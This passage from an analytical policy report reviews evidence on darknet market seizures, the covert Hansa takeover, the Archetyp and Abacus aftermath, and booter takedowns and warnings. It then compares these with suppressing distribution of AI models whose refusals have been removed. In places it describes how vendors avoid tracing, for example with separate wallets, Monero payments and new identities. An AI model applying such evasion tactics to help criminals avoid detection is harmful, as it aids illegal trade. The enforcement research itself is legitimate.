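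After the 2017 closures, the number of sellers active on several markets fell by 97 percent and stayed low for the rest of the period. The number of buyers using several markets increased, and the network they formed had fully recovered by 2019. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues conclude that resilience depends mostly on buyers. If customers already have accounts elsewhere, any seller can reach them there, including one who has never sold on a darknet market.

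The 97 percent fall is hard to reconcile with Ouellet and colleagues' finding that vendors were spread across many stolen-data markets in early 2021. Bitcoin data may have missed sellers who became more careful. A seller who uses a separate wallet for each market can look like several unconnected people, and payments in Monero don't appear at all. The recovery among buyers is more reliable evidence, because such concealment would make the buyers' network look smaller than it was.

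### The seizure of Archetyp

A German-led police operation shut down Archetyp, the market that had taken in the Swedish vendors, in June 2025. Archetyp had about 3,200 vendors and had handled at least €250 million in drug sales over more than five years, according to *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025). Police arrested its administrator and seven other people. The market had grown partly by attracting vendors from closed markets and encouraging them to post signed messages linking their new accounts to their old ones.

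Those vendors had to move again. Fares, who followed the aftermath through open sources, reports that they were back on discussion forums within hours, showing proof of identity and telling buyers that business would continue. They arranged the move over encrypted messaging, and many went first to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. Within 48 hours, fraudsters had launched a fake "Archetyp V2" and were impersonating well-known vendors in refund scams.

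Abacus did not last long as a refuge. The new arrivals overloaded the site, and in late June users began complaining that they couldn't withdraw their money. Deposits fell from an average of $230,000 a day in mid-June to $13,000 by July 10, according to TRM Labs figures reported by AMBCrypto. The administrator blamed an attack on the site and the influx from Archetyp. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* concludes that the operators probably took the money, although it can't rule out a secret police seizure.

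The Archetyp raid may have contributed to this second closure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, TRM Labs points out that leading markets become priority targets for police, which may have persuaded the administrator to leave early. The new users' deposits also made an exit scam more profitable. Gathering on one large market helps vendors and buyers find each other, but here it also exposed them to a second loss within weeks.

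Some vendors avoid that risk by leaving markets altogether. TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* reports that many now sell directly through encrypted messaging apps, where fees are lower and police have no central market to close. This suits vendors with regular customers, but first-time buyers would find it harder because they would have no public listings to search and no market to hold their payment.

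### Closures filter out casual users

ElBahrawy's team measured how many people resumed trading soon after a market closed. About 38 percent of all users in their data made only one transaction, so many would never have come back anyway. The team therefore looked at "returning users", people active on a given day who had also been active in the previous week. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users on another market was 85 percent of what the team would have expected without the closure. That figure is high, but it describes regular users, so we can learn little from it about occasional ones.

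The people who moved had traded far more than those who stopped, with a median volume of $3,883 compared with $387. These totals include payments to other people outside the markets. On the closed market alone, the medians were $263 and $74, a ratio of about three and a half. Vendors may account for part of the difference, because they handle more money than buyers and the figures combine the two groups.

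*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* counts as migrants only people who started using another market after the closure. This may also exclude some of the most committed users, since someone who already traded on both markets could carry on without being counted. The real difference between those who continue and those who stop may therefore be larger.

Vendors' careers are just as uneven. *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'* (Booij, Verburgh and colleagues, 2021) used PGP keys to trace 2,925 vendors across markets between 2011 and 2015. Fifty vendors, fewer than 2 percent, made at least 31 percent of the revenue. About 80 percent of careers fell into a group that lasted four months on average, and the median vendor in that group sold about $3,000 of goods in total.

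These short careers make closures look more effective than they are. If a typical small vendor lasts four months, many would quit within any period of a few weeks, with or without a raid. Some of the 185 vendors who disappeared after Silk Road 2.0 closed would probably have quit anyway. The 85 percent figure for returning users is more informative because it accounts for normal turnover.

### Why losing users may not reduce harm much

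A closure can drive away many people while leaving most of the trade intact. Suppose a market has equal numbers of migrants and non-migrants, and everyone trades the median amount for their group. If all the non-migrants quit, the market loses half its users but only 9 percent of its trade, because the non-migrants' median of $387 is 9 percent of the two medians combined.

Actual spending is even more concentrated. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that 5 percent of buyers spent 92 percent of the money. Each spent more than $23,000, which suggests that many were dealers buying stock. The drugs they bought would have reached people who had never visited a darknet market, so those people would gain little protection if a market lost its casual customers.

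Harm isn't exactly proportional to spending, though. A casual buyer may be trying a drug for the first time and have no other way to get it. Preventing that purchase could matter a great deal to that buyer but would barely change total sales. Heavy users face more risk from repeated use and are also more likely to find another market. Closures therefore probably do more to stop people from starting than to reduce harm among regular buyers.

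Download counts for a harmful AI model could mislead in the same way as counts of market users, because they could fall sharply while the few people who do most of the harm continue.

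## Did the police takeover of Hansa do more than an ordinary seizure?

When police only take down a website, vendors keep their keys, stock and regular customers, so they can start again elsewhere. In 2017 Dutch police tried to damage users' confidence that any market was safe. They took over Hansa, a large European darknet market, ran it in secret for nearly four weeks, and then publicly announced what they had done.

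### Operation Bayonet

Most writers use the name Operation Bayonet for the whole campaign against AlphaBay and Hansa, but IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) calls the Dutch part Operation GraveSac. The fullest account is WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*, based on interviews with two Dutch officers. The American and German authorities did not respond to the magazine's questions, so parts of the story come only from the Dutch police.

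The operation began in autumn 2016, when a security company found one of Hansa's test servers in a Dutch data centre. Police copied the market's servers and found old chat logs containing the full names of its two German administrators. The administrators then moved the site, perhaps because they had noticed the copying. Police found it again in April 2017 by tracing a bitcoin payment to a hosting company in Lithuania.

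Soon afterwards the FBI told the Dutch team that it was about to close AlphaBay. Hansa had about 3,600 vendors, while AlphaBay had about 40,000 vendors and more than 200,000 customers, according to US Justice Department figures. The Dutch realised that AlphaBay's users would need a new market and that many would pick Hansa.

On June 20 German police arrested Hansa's administrators, using an existing investigation into a pirated e-book site as cover. The two men handed over their passwords, and within three days Dutch police had moved the whole market to their own servers. Neither the users nor the site's four moderators seem to have noticed. Officers took turns impersonating the administrators and settled disputes between buyers and vendors. They also altered the site so that it recorded messages before encrypting them, which gave them many buyers' home addresses. They deleted every product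 photo and passed it off as a technical fault. When vendors uploaded the photos again, hidden location data revealed where more than 50 of the vendors were.

AlphaBay went offline on July 5, and the FBI said nothing because it wanted the closure to look like an exit scam. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the plan was to hit users harder by letting them think they were just moving to another market, with the aim of "breaking the trust".

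More than 5,000 people a day were soon registering on Hansa, eight times the usual number. Dutch law required the police to report every transaction to Europol, the EU's police agency. They could not keep up, so they closed registration for about ten days. One user reportedly sold a Hansa account for $40. On July 13 the press reported that police were behind AlphaBay's closure, but forum users kept recommending Hansa. Police shut Hansa down on July 20 and announced that they had been running it.

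### The vendors who turned up at Dream

Dream then became the largest market. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) tracked new arrivals using the registration dates on users' pages in Dream's discussion forum. About 20 people a day joined in the first half of 2017. From July the number rose above 60, and on some days it reached 180.

Between July 1 and September 1, the new arrivals included 220 vendors. The researchers looked up each one's username and PGP key in a search engine that covered several markets. Half had sold on AlphaBay only, 8 percent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2 percent on Hansa only. The other 40 percent had no traceable past. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 percent, but its chart and its count of traceable vendors both fit 50.)

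Of the 131 traceable vendors, 66 percent kept both their name and their key, 20 percent changed only the key, 8 percent changed only the name, and 6 percent changed both. The few who changed both could still be traced because they made mistakes, such as registering the new key with an old email address. Vendors who avoided such mistakes would be counted among the 40 percent with no traceable history.

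AlphaBay's vendors arrived in large numbers right after it closed. Around July 22, just after Hansa closed, the number of arrivals from Hansa stopped growing, while the number of vendors with no known history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many vendors abandoned their reputations and started over, and they see "the first signs of a game-changing police intervention".

Vendors lose money when they start over without their reputation. After Evolution's exit scam, Eschenbaum and Liebert found that vendors who reopened elsewhere with no ratings lowered their prices by up to 9 percent. The discount was largest after seven to nine weeks and disappeared after 12 or 13. The average vendor lost about $4,800 in revenue. These vendors could still use their old keys to prove who they were, so someone hiding their past completely would probably lose more. Even then, the loss would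 be unlikely to put a vendor out of business.

The evidence that vendors started over in large numbers is also weaker than it first appears. Van Wegberg and Verburgh accept that some of the roughly 88 vendors with no known past may have been beginners. They do not report how many such vendors joined Dream in an ordinary month, so we can't tell whether 88 was unusual. Dream had just become the market leader, which would have drawn beginners anyway.

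The small number of Hansa vendors who registered on Dream is less surprising given that Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay. About 110 of AlphaBay's 40,000 vendors registered on Dream. At the same rate, about ten of Hansa's 3,600 would have done so. The actual count was four or five who had sold only on Hansa, plus about 18 who had sold on both Hansa and AlphaBay. The data exclude Hansa vendors who already had a Dream account.

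Username changes are weak evidence about the takeover's effects because they largely stopped when Hansa closed. Most vendors who changed their names therefore did so before police revealed their control of the site.

The share of vendors who took precautions also depends on how the researchers matched their records. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier version by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, reported that only 54 percent of 117 traceable vendors, or about 63, had changed nothing. The later figure was 66 percent, or about 86 vendors. Since the later sample had only 14 more vendors, the researchers seem to have reclassified at least nine of the original ones.

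### Measuring trust through vendors' incomes

Another researcher, Chua, tested whether the operation damaged trust by comparing the incomes of vendors with different ratings. A buyer who trusts a market can take a chance on a four-star vendor, because the site holds the payment and its staff can settle a dispute. A buyer who suspects that the staff are thieves or police has to rely mainly on the vendor's record, and should prefer five-star vendors more strongly. A wider income gap between five-star and four-star vendors is therefore a sign that buyers trust the market less.

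Chua used a regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to several factors at once, to test whether the relative gap in revenue between five-star and four-star vendors changed at each stage of the operation. A change that raises or lowers every vendor's revenue by the same proportion, such as a general slump, does not affect this gap.

The conventional takedown had no significant effect on trust by this measure, but the impersonation stage widened the earnings gap between five-star and four-star vendors by 32.5 percentage points. If five-star vendors had been earning 40 percent more, they would then earn 72.5 percent more.

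Buyers' comments fit this explanation. Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, read discussions on two Reddit forums about darknet markets. In the first week after AlphaBay closed, when the most popular theory was an exit scam, 132 comments discussed whether to go on trading. Only nine (7 percent) came from people who planned to leave or take a break.

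After the police role became known, about 15 percent of the comments that stated a plan came from people who intended to stop. Many of the others set conditions, such as making only small purchases, directly from vendors they already trusted. This kind of change would widen the income gap.

Some users also reasoned that because police had steered everyone to Hansa, the next market people recommended was probably a trap too. Police have since set up decoy attack-for-hire sites to spread similar distrust. Such distrust might, in principle, also discourage people from downloading altered AI models.

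Forum comments are weak evidence of what people did, though. Bradley and Stringhini could not check whether the commenters used darknet markets or were telling the truth, and some people may have quit without announcing it.

Chua's measure has weaknesses of its own. Even in ordinary conditions, a good reputation does not always raise prices. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade*, cite a review in which about 41 percent of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. They examine whether this is because reputation matters more for risky goods. If it does, a shift towards riskier drugs could widen the income gap even if buyers trusted the market as much as before.

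A bigger problem is that the effects of the AlphaBay and Hansa closures are hard to separate. Hansa closed only 15 days after AlphaBay, and some users lost money on both sites. Two ordinary closures so close together might also have made buyers more cautious. The AlphaBay seizure was also unusual, because for the first week many users thought the operators had robbed them. The contrast between the two stages suggests that the takeover damaged trust more than a plain seizure would have, but it can't show how much of the damage came from the impersonation.

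### Did sales fall, or only change hands?

The income gap between vendors can widen whether or not total sales fall. If a five-star vendor earns $140 a day and a four-star vendor earns $100, the gap is 40 percent. It grows to 72.5 percent if the first vendor's income rises to about $152 and the second's falls to $88, which leaves total sales at $240. It grows by the same amount if the five-star vendor stays at $140 and the other drops to $81, but then total sales fall by about 8 percent. We need figures for the trade as a whole to know which happened.

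The best trade figures for that summer come from a team that was already collecting data on several markets when the closures began. The University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (2017) reports that total weekly trade dropped after AlphaBay closed, while Hansa's more than doubled the following week. Total trade returned to its previous level in less than a month. On its face, this suggests that the takeover changed where people traded and with whom, but did not reduce sales for long.

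But the data are a poor test of Hansa's effect, because they run only from May to July and Hansa closed on July 20. The team also estimated sales from customer reviews, which people often post days or weeks after buying, so many of the reviews from late July would have been for orders placed before anyone knew about the takeover. The figures show a quick recovery from AlphaBay's closure, but they are weak evidence of what buyers did after learning that police had been running Hansa.

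A count by the security firm Cyberint covers only the relevant week, July 24 to 31. According to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, sales appeared to have fallen since the closures, while listings on some sites rose by nearly 30 percent. Dream gained more than 3,000 listings, bringing its total to over 98,800. Vendors were evidently still willing to advertise, but buyers may have been holding back.

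ElBahrawy's team recorded growth in Bitcoin payments until the end of 2018, which rules out a long-term collapse but not a smaller lasting loss. The most likely outcome is a short drop in sales and a somewhat longer shift towards vendors with strong reputations. This shift could even help the biggest dealers, since frightened buyers have more reason to choose them over newcomers.

### How long the distrust lasted

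Nobody seems to have repeated van Wegberg and Verburgh's test over a longer period. Their data end in September 2017, about six weeks after Hansa closed, and the search engine they used to trace vendors shut down that December. Nicolas Christin, who helped measure the recovery after the Silk Road takedown, told WIRED that the Hansa operation caused "a lot of upheaval" in the short term, but he did not know whether the effect had lasted.

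Ladegaard counted available markets, and Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues counted sellers active on several markets. Both counts stayed low long after that summer, which is consistent with lasting caution. But neither result separates the effect of the Hansa takeover from that of the closure of AlphaBay, a much larger market.

Users also responded by making markets less dependent on trust, which makes later takeovers less useful to police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* describes a new site that checked vendors' usernames and PGP fingerprints, and markets that let buyers pay vendors directly instead of leaving money on deposit. Some sellers moved to ordinary chat and shopping platforms. Reddit users blamed Hansa's automatic encryption for making people lazy, since police could not have read messages that users had encrypted themselves.

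By 2025, the fear of joining another market secretly run by police no longer seemed to slow users down much. Global Initiative describes users' migration after the Archetyp seizure as faster and larger than earlier ones, helped by messaging tools that had become a fallback after AlphaBay closed.

### The costs of running a criminal market

About 27,000 transactions took place on Hansa while police controlled it. The officers also improved the service. Gert Ras, the head of the Dutch unit, told WIRED that "the quality really went up."

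The police banned only one product, fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a small error in the dose can kill. The ban came on July 18, two days before the site closed, so they allowed fentanyl sales for most of the time they were in charge. Haandrikman said one of Hansa's staff had started the discussion about banning it and the police had supported the idea.

Ras defended the sales by saying that they "would have taken place anyway" on a different market. Most of them probably would have, but Hansa was attractive partly because police kept it running well while its largest competitor was offline. Closing it at once would probably have prevented some purchases for at least a few days. Ras's defence is also hard to reconcile with the case for closing markets at all. An ordinary seizure would achieve nothing if every buyer went elsewhere, but if some would have stopped buying, police enabled sales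 that they could have prevented.

In return, police gained information. By early 2018 they had data on 420,000 users and had arrested a dozen of Hansa's top vendors and seized 1,200 bitcoins. They had also visited about 50 buyers at home to warn them, and DEA (2018) announced further visits to suspected buyers identified through the Hansa data. Some of this would have been possible without the takeover, because police had copied Hansa's entire transaction history months earlier. Running the site gave them readable messages, vendors' locations and a much larger group of people to watch.

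*AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017) reports that police passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol. A buyer might get a warning or go to prison, depending on the country. Officers also tricked 64 vendors into opening a file that sent their computers' internet addresses to the police. The officers could not have known beforehand where each computer was, so they may have gathered evidence in countries where Dutch law gave them no authority.

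A Dutch judicial authority approved the takeover in advance, which gave the police a legal basis in the Netherlands. The approval did not settle every question about the evidence, and van Wegberg and colleagues expected the courts to decide whether the operation was lawful.

Many Reddit users called the police hypocrites for helping drug sales. They also argued that attacks on markets make drug use more dangerous, since people who lose access to a seller they know may buy from someone worse. These users had an obvious interest in saying so, but the risk is real for anyone who is dependent on a drug and cannot wait. If they no longer trust the markets, they may turn to a stranger with no reviews.

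## Do arrests and warnings deter sellers and customers?

The Hansa takeover made users doubt the markets, but most of them still had little reason to expect prison, even though a US court had sentenced Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road, to life in prison in May 2015. The judge justified the sentence partly as a warning to anyone thinking of following his example.

### Trade after Ulbricht's sentence

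If the warning worked, trade should have fallen or grown more slowly when the news came out. Ladegaard's *We know where you are, what you are doing and we will catch you* (2018) tests this with ten months of daily trade data from two large markets. Revenue rose after periods of heavy news coverage of police work, and also after Ulbricht's conviction and sentence.

Ladegaard estimated sales on Agora from customers' feedback. According to Boston College, where he did the research, sales by vendors shipping from the United States rose from less than $40,000 a day to more than $100,000 within two weeks of the Silk Road founder's sentence, and international sales rose from $100,000 to $250,000. In an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Silk Road Founder's Sentence Sparks Surge In Dark Web Drug Deals*, Ladegaard suggests that the news coverage made more people aware of the markets.

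Publicity seems too slow to explain such a jump. Within two weeks, a newcomer who read about the sentencing would have to install Tor, buy bitcoin, choose a vendor, wait for the parcel and leave feedback. The increase could also reflect the end of an outage or a program that copied more of the site than before.

Agora had also lost its main rival, Evolution, in March, so its sales might have grown that spring whatever sentence the court gave. The results are good evidence against a large fall in trade, but they don't show that the sentence increased trade.

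The data are also a poor test of whether the sentence had the effect the judge intended. The judge wanted to deter people who might run a market, but the data describe vendors and buyers, who could expect much lighter penalties. Ulbricht had been in custody since October 2013, so his sentence changed only the expected severity of punishment, not the expected chance of getting caught.

Operation Onymous did give people such information by showing that police could find several hidden sites at once. Many dealers then retired, and activity fell even on markets that police had not touched. The comparison suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, though Onymous also closed markets, which alone would have reduced trade.

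### Arresting vendors and visiting buyers

Arresting a vendor is a more direct warning to other vendors that they could be next. The effect is hard to measure because the vendor's customers can switch to a competitor on the same site, so total sales may barely change. Many arrests also follow a market seizure, as they did after Hansa, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the closure.

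The home visits to Hansa buyers rarely led to more than a warning. The Next Web reports that Dutch police made 37 visits, took one buyer who had ordered 150 ecstasy pills into custody, and let the rest off. The visits reached fewer than one in 11,000 of the users in the Hansa data. Buyers in the Netherlands were more likely to be visited, but so few visits can deter many people only if those people hear about them and overestimate their own risk.

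Prosecutions can also help the people they are meant to deter. Ladegaard describes market users who studied court evidence to learn how police had caught others and how to avoid the same mistakes.

### Booters, a market where researchers can count the crimes

Deterrence is easier to measure in the market for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription usually costs $10 to $20, and customers need no technical skill. Many are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and many wrongly believe this is legal.

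A common type of attack bounces traffic off badly configured servers. Researchers run decoy servers that look badly configured but record the attacker's target instead of passing on the traffic. Most booters also publish a running total of their attacks as advertising.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used data from decoy servers to model weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal patterns and underlying growth. It found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected level, and matched each to an event. The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its length.

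| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| UK court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, alongside other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
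| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Attacks did not fall more after harsher sentences. The two apparent successes followed a suspended sentence for the vDOS defendant and, for the Mirai defendant, home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. A 19-year-old who ran a different booter got two years in April 2017, with no significant fall in attacks. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect. Even the two apparent successes may be coincidences, because the researchers found dips in attacks and then looked for events that might explain them, and the period included about a dozen police and court events.

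The longest fall, 13 weeks, came after HackForums closed its booter section, the only event in the table that involved no arrest or sentence. The forum's owner had received a phone call from an FBI agent, and the closure took away an important place for booters to advertise. Fear may have prolonged the effect, since police in 13 countries made 34 arrests during those weeks in an operation against booter users.

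Enforcement can also provoke more attacks. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for four weeks after the Webstresser seizure, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led it. Attacks on Russian targets did not fall significantly, which Collier and colleagues attribute to Russia's approach to extradition. But attacks on Russian targets fell by a third after the FBI operation that December, so extradition can't be the whole explanation.

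### Warnings in search results

In late December 2017 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) began buying Google adverts to warn people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. In January the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and received 517 clicks (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*).

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both series at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the slope rose to 6.8 for the United States and fell to −0.1 for the UK. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and started growing again.

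Other events could have contributed to the British plateau. A UK court handed down the vDOS sentence within days of the first adverts. After the Webstresser seizure in April, Europol announced that 250 of the site's British users would receive visits or warnings. Many people who attack British targets live elsewhere and would never have seen the adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite data from one booter in which only 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands.

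The researchers also tried to repeat the result with seven later campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They compared attacks on these countries with attacks on six European countries that had no campaign. The effects were mixed, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Some campaigns were weak tests, though, because Google ended the Norwegian one early for an alleged breach of its rules, and the last round of adverts also covered other kinds of hacking.

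Warnings have had mixed results in other settings too. In experiments that Moneva and Leukfeldt review, warning banners did not reduce the number of computer intrusions, but they seemed to shorten them. In another experiment, some warnings halved visits to a website advertising barely legal pornography. That audience was probably more casual than people already breaking into computers.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

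Police tried a broader approach in December 2022. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old in the UK. In May 2023 police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on unusually good data about what followed. Some of the researchers had tested and ranked booters for the police beforehand, and the team hosted the page that visitors to a seized site saw. They also had website traffic estimates, four sets of attack records, and messages from forums and chat channels.

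Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. Some operators extended customers' subscriptions to make up for the interruption. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

Their customers were slower to return. Traffic to the sites that reopened after the first wave was 80 to 90 percent below what the seized domains had received. The second wave cut traffic by another 70 percent, but it recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave left a smaller and more committed group of users.

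Attacks fell much less than traffic. Weekly attacks recorded by one network of decoy servers fell from about 45,000 to 25,000, and those recorded by another fell from 80,000 to 40,000. The totals booters published fell from 55 million to 45 million a week. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40 percent. It lasted six weeks at most, and the second wave had no significant effect in any of the four datasets.

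Even the first result is imprecise. After adjusting for trends and seasonal patterns, attacks recorded by the first decoy network fell by an estimated 39 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 62 percent. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets had recorded a significant fall a year earlier, when there was no comparable takedown. Police action may therefore not explain all of the 2022 fall, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

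Attacks could recover even though the returning sites had little activity, because customers could use other booters. Two major booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. They did not grow much after the first wave, and many small new booters replaced the lost supply.

Visits are also a poor measure of demand, because one customer can order many attacks. For about six weeks, a seized booter received a surge of around 500 automated requests a day, most of them from one account. The account probably belonged to a reseller whose software had not detected that the site was gone.

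Most of the booters in the second wave belonged to people who had already lost a site and decided to continue. The wave could not include the 23 operations that had closed for good after the first, so it is not evidence that police pressure had stopped working on operators in general.

### Decoy booters and the fear of arrest

Before the first wave, the NCA set up several fake booters, expecting customers to look for a new site once the real ones went down. People who registered saw a warning about the law, and police visited a small number of them. The NCA's main aim was to make users suspicious of every booter and more aware of the risk, not to gather evidence.

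The fake sites received 7,001 visits over about two months, peaking at 1,234 on December 30, 2022. That peak was equal to around a third of that day's visits to the first-wave booters, counting both seized and reopened domains. Interest faded within about a week. The NCA revealed the operation in March 2023, so people who had never visited a fake site could also start to wonder which booters were real.

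Vu and colleagues looked for signs of deterrence in 1,704 posts on HackForums and 34,438 messages in booters' Telegram channels. Five years earlier, forum members had mostly mocked the abilities of British police. Now some discussed the likelihood of arrest, and far fewer believed booters were legal. One member warned others to stay away from booter sites because the NCA was setting traps, but added that the operators would keep making plenty of money.

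These posts were few, and the NCA had prompted many of the discussions by posting on the forum. HackForums had also banned booter adverts in 2016, so its members were no longer typical customers. The Telegram channels are more relevant. Messages in the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 in the two months after the first wave. Users may have been afraid, or they may have lost interest in a broken service.

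The day after the first seizures, one operator wrote that booters were a risky source of income and that more police action was coming. Others offered their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. Only two of the 23 operations that closed announced that they were giving up, so fear may not explain the other 21 closures.

### Warning 75,000 users at once

Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign behind these seizures, contacted users on a much larger scale in April 2026. A Europol press release quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* describes a week of action in which 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters. Police also made four arrests, carried out searches and took down 53 domains.

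According to FastNetMon's *Europol-backed Operation PowerOFF targets DDoS-for-hire ecosystem, contacts 75,000+ users* (2026), Europol also described measures to reach people before they bought an attack. These included removing more than 100 web addresses from search results, buying adverts aimed at people looking for booters, and sending blockchain warnings to people who paid for attacks.

Four arrests against 75,000 warnings make punishment look very unlikely. Even if all four people arrested were ordinary users, that would be about one arrest for every 19,000 people warned. But someone who gets a letter learns that police know who they are, which may make punishment feel much more likely without any change in sentencing. Unlike home visits, letters are also cheap enough to send to a large share of users.

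It is unclear whether the arrests and warnings reduced attacks. Europol's figures count police actions rather than attacks. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports eight seized domains and a new advertising campaign, but not whether attacks changed.

*Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) cites figures from the security company Link11 showing that attacks on European organisations fell by 42 percent in the first half of 2026, though the remaining attacks reached new highs in intensity. The April operation can't explain most of the fall, because more than half of that period had already passed. If attacks had otherwise held steady, the operation would have had to stop nearly all of them immediately to produce a fall that large. Police had also disrupted four large attack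 networks in March.

### Casual users, committed operators

Booter customers seem to be mostly casual. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor. Three-quarters of visitors tried only one seized site. A small obstacle can deter such customers. When PayPal cut off booters' accounts, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues.

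Darknet drug buyers have to install Tor and buy cryptocurrency before their first order, and many people who give up easily never get that far. Warnings may therefore deter these buyers less than the booter results suggest.

Operators who survive a first seizure are much harder to deter. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, describes a DDoS-for-hire service with more than 550,000 users that lost a domain in 2022 and was still running in September 2026, when US authorities seized it again. Over eight years, the Justice Department has charged 12 people with helping to run such services. When the risk of being charged is that low, longer sentences would add little deterrence, but a higher chance of arrest might add more.

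The evidence best supports seizing many services at once while making replacements harder to find. HackForums took away booters' advertising, and after the 2022 seizures a major directory of booters shut itself down. Warnings are a sensible addition because they are cheap, with Vu and colleagues putting the cost of the NCA's first adverts at a few thousand pounds. But police ran the seizures, arrests and decoys together in 2022, so nobody can say how much each contributed. No good evidence supports relying on severe sentences alone.

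Timing could make a short effect more useful. A 30 percent fall in attacks lasting six weeks prevents less than two weeks of attacks, but it may spare victims more if it covers a school holiday, when many customers have time to play games. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a success if booters became a niche tool for committed criminals instead of an easy one for teenagers.

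The same tactics would be harder to use against model weights. The NCA could truthfully warn people in its adverts that they were about to break the law, but downloading a model with its refusals removed is legal in most places unless a law covers that kind of tool. A booter's customers also have to return to a website for every attack, which gives police repeated chances to block or warn them, while someone who has downloaded a model does not need to return.

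## How does a model file differ from a seller on a market?

A drug user who finishes one parcel has to order another, so darknet markets depend on repeat sales. Every order involves a payment, a postal address and a parcel, any of which can go wrong or give police a lead. The buyer also has to trust the vendor again each time, because the next parcel may be less pure than the last.

Someone who wants a model's weights needs to download them only once. The file doesn't degrade with use, and its holder can copy it for almost nothing. If the uploader disappears, people who already have the file keep it, and any of them can upload it again. A hosted service is more like a drug vendor, since it has an operator and its customers keep coming back.

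Deleting a file affects only people who have not yet downloaded it. Suppose 500 people a day download a harmful model. If the host deletes it after one day, 500 people have a copy, and if the host waits a month, 15,000 do. A raid on a drug market in its third year still interrupts every customer's supply, but by then nearly everyone who wanted a model file may already have it.

### Checking a file from a stranger

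Downloading a file also requires less trust than buying drugs. A program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. If someone reliable has published the hash of the original, anyone can check a stranger's copy against it. Police damaged confidence in darknet markets by secretly running one of them, Hansa, but would find it harder to make people doubt a file those people can check themselves.

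A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so it doesn't help a downloader judge a new derivative that nobody reliable has examined. Such a file may work badly or contain malicious code. Evidence from pirated files suggests that this risk is greater for altered files than for plain copies. For *Clickonomics* (2013), Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues downloaded 194 files through links on two large piracy sites, most of them from anonymous uploaders, and at least 93 percent appeared genuine. Light Blue Touchpaper's *App-solutely Modded* (2025) reports that phone apps altered by outsiders were 10 times more likely to be malicious than the official versions on Android, and 33 times more likely on iPhones. Refusal-stripped models are altered files too, so a redistributor's reputation may still matter.

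Hosts can also use hashes to automatically reject any upload that matches a deleted file. But compressing a model or training it a little further changes the hash, so this method stops only exact copies.

### What makes a file easier to suppress

Large models are awkward to share because somebody has to pay to store and send them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes. Danaher and Smith (2014) note in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that film piracy lagged behind music piracy because films were larger and took longer to transfer. File size became less of an obstacle as technology improved, and the same may happen with models. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the 140 gigabytes to 35, and an adapter is much smaller still.

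Hardware is a bigger obstacle for models than for films, which play on any phone. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent machines from a company that could refuse to serve them. This obstacle shrinks as smaller models improve.

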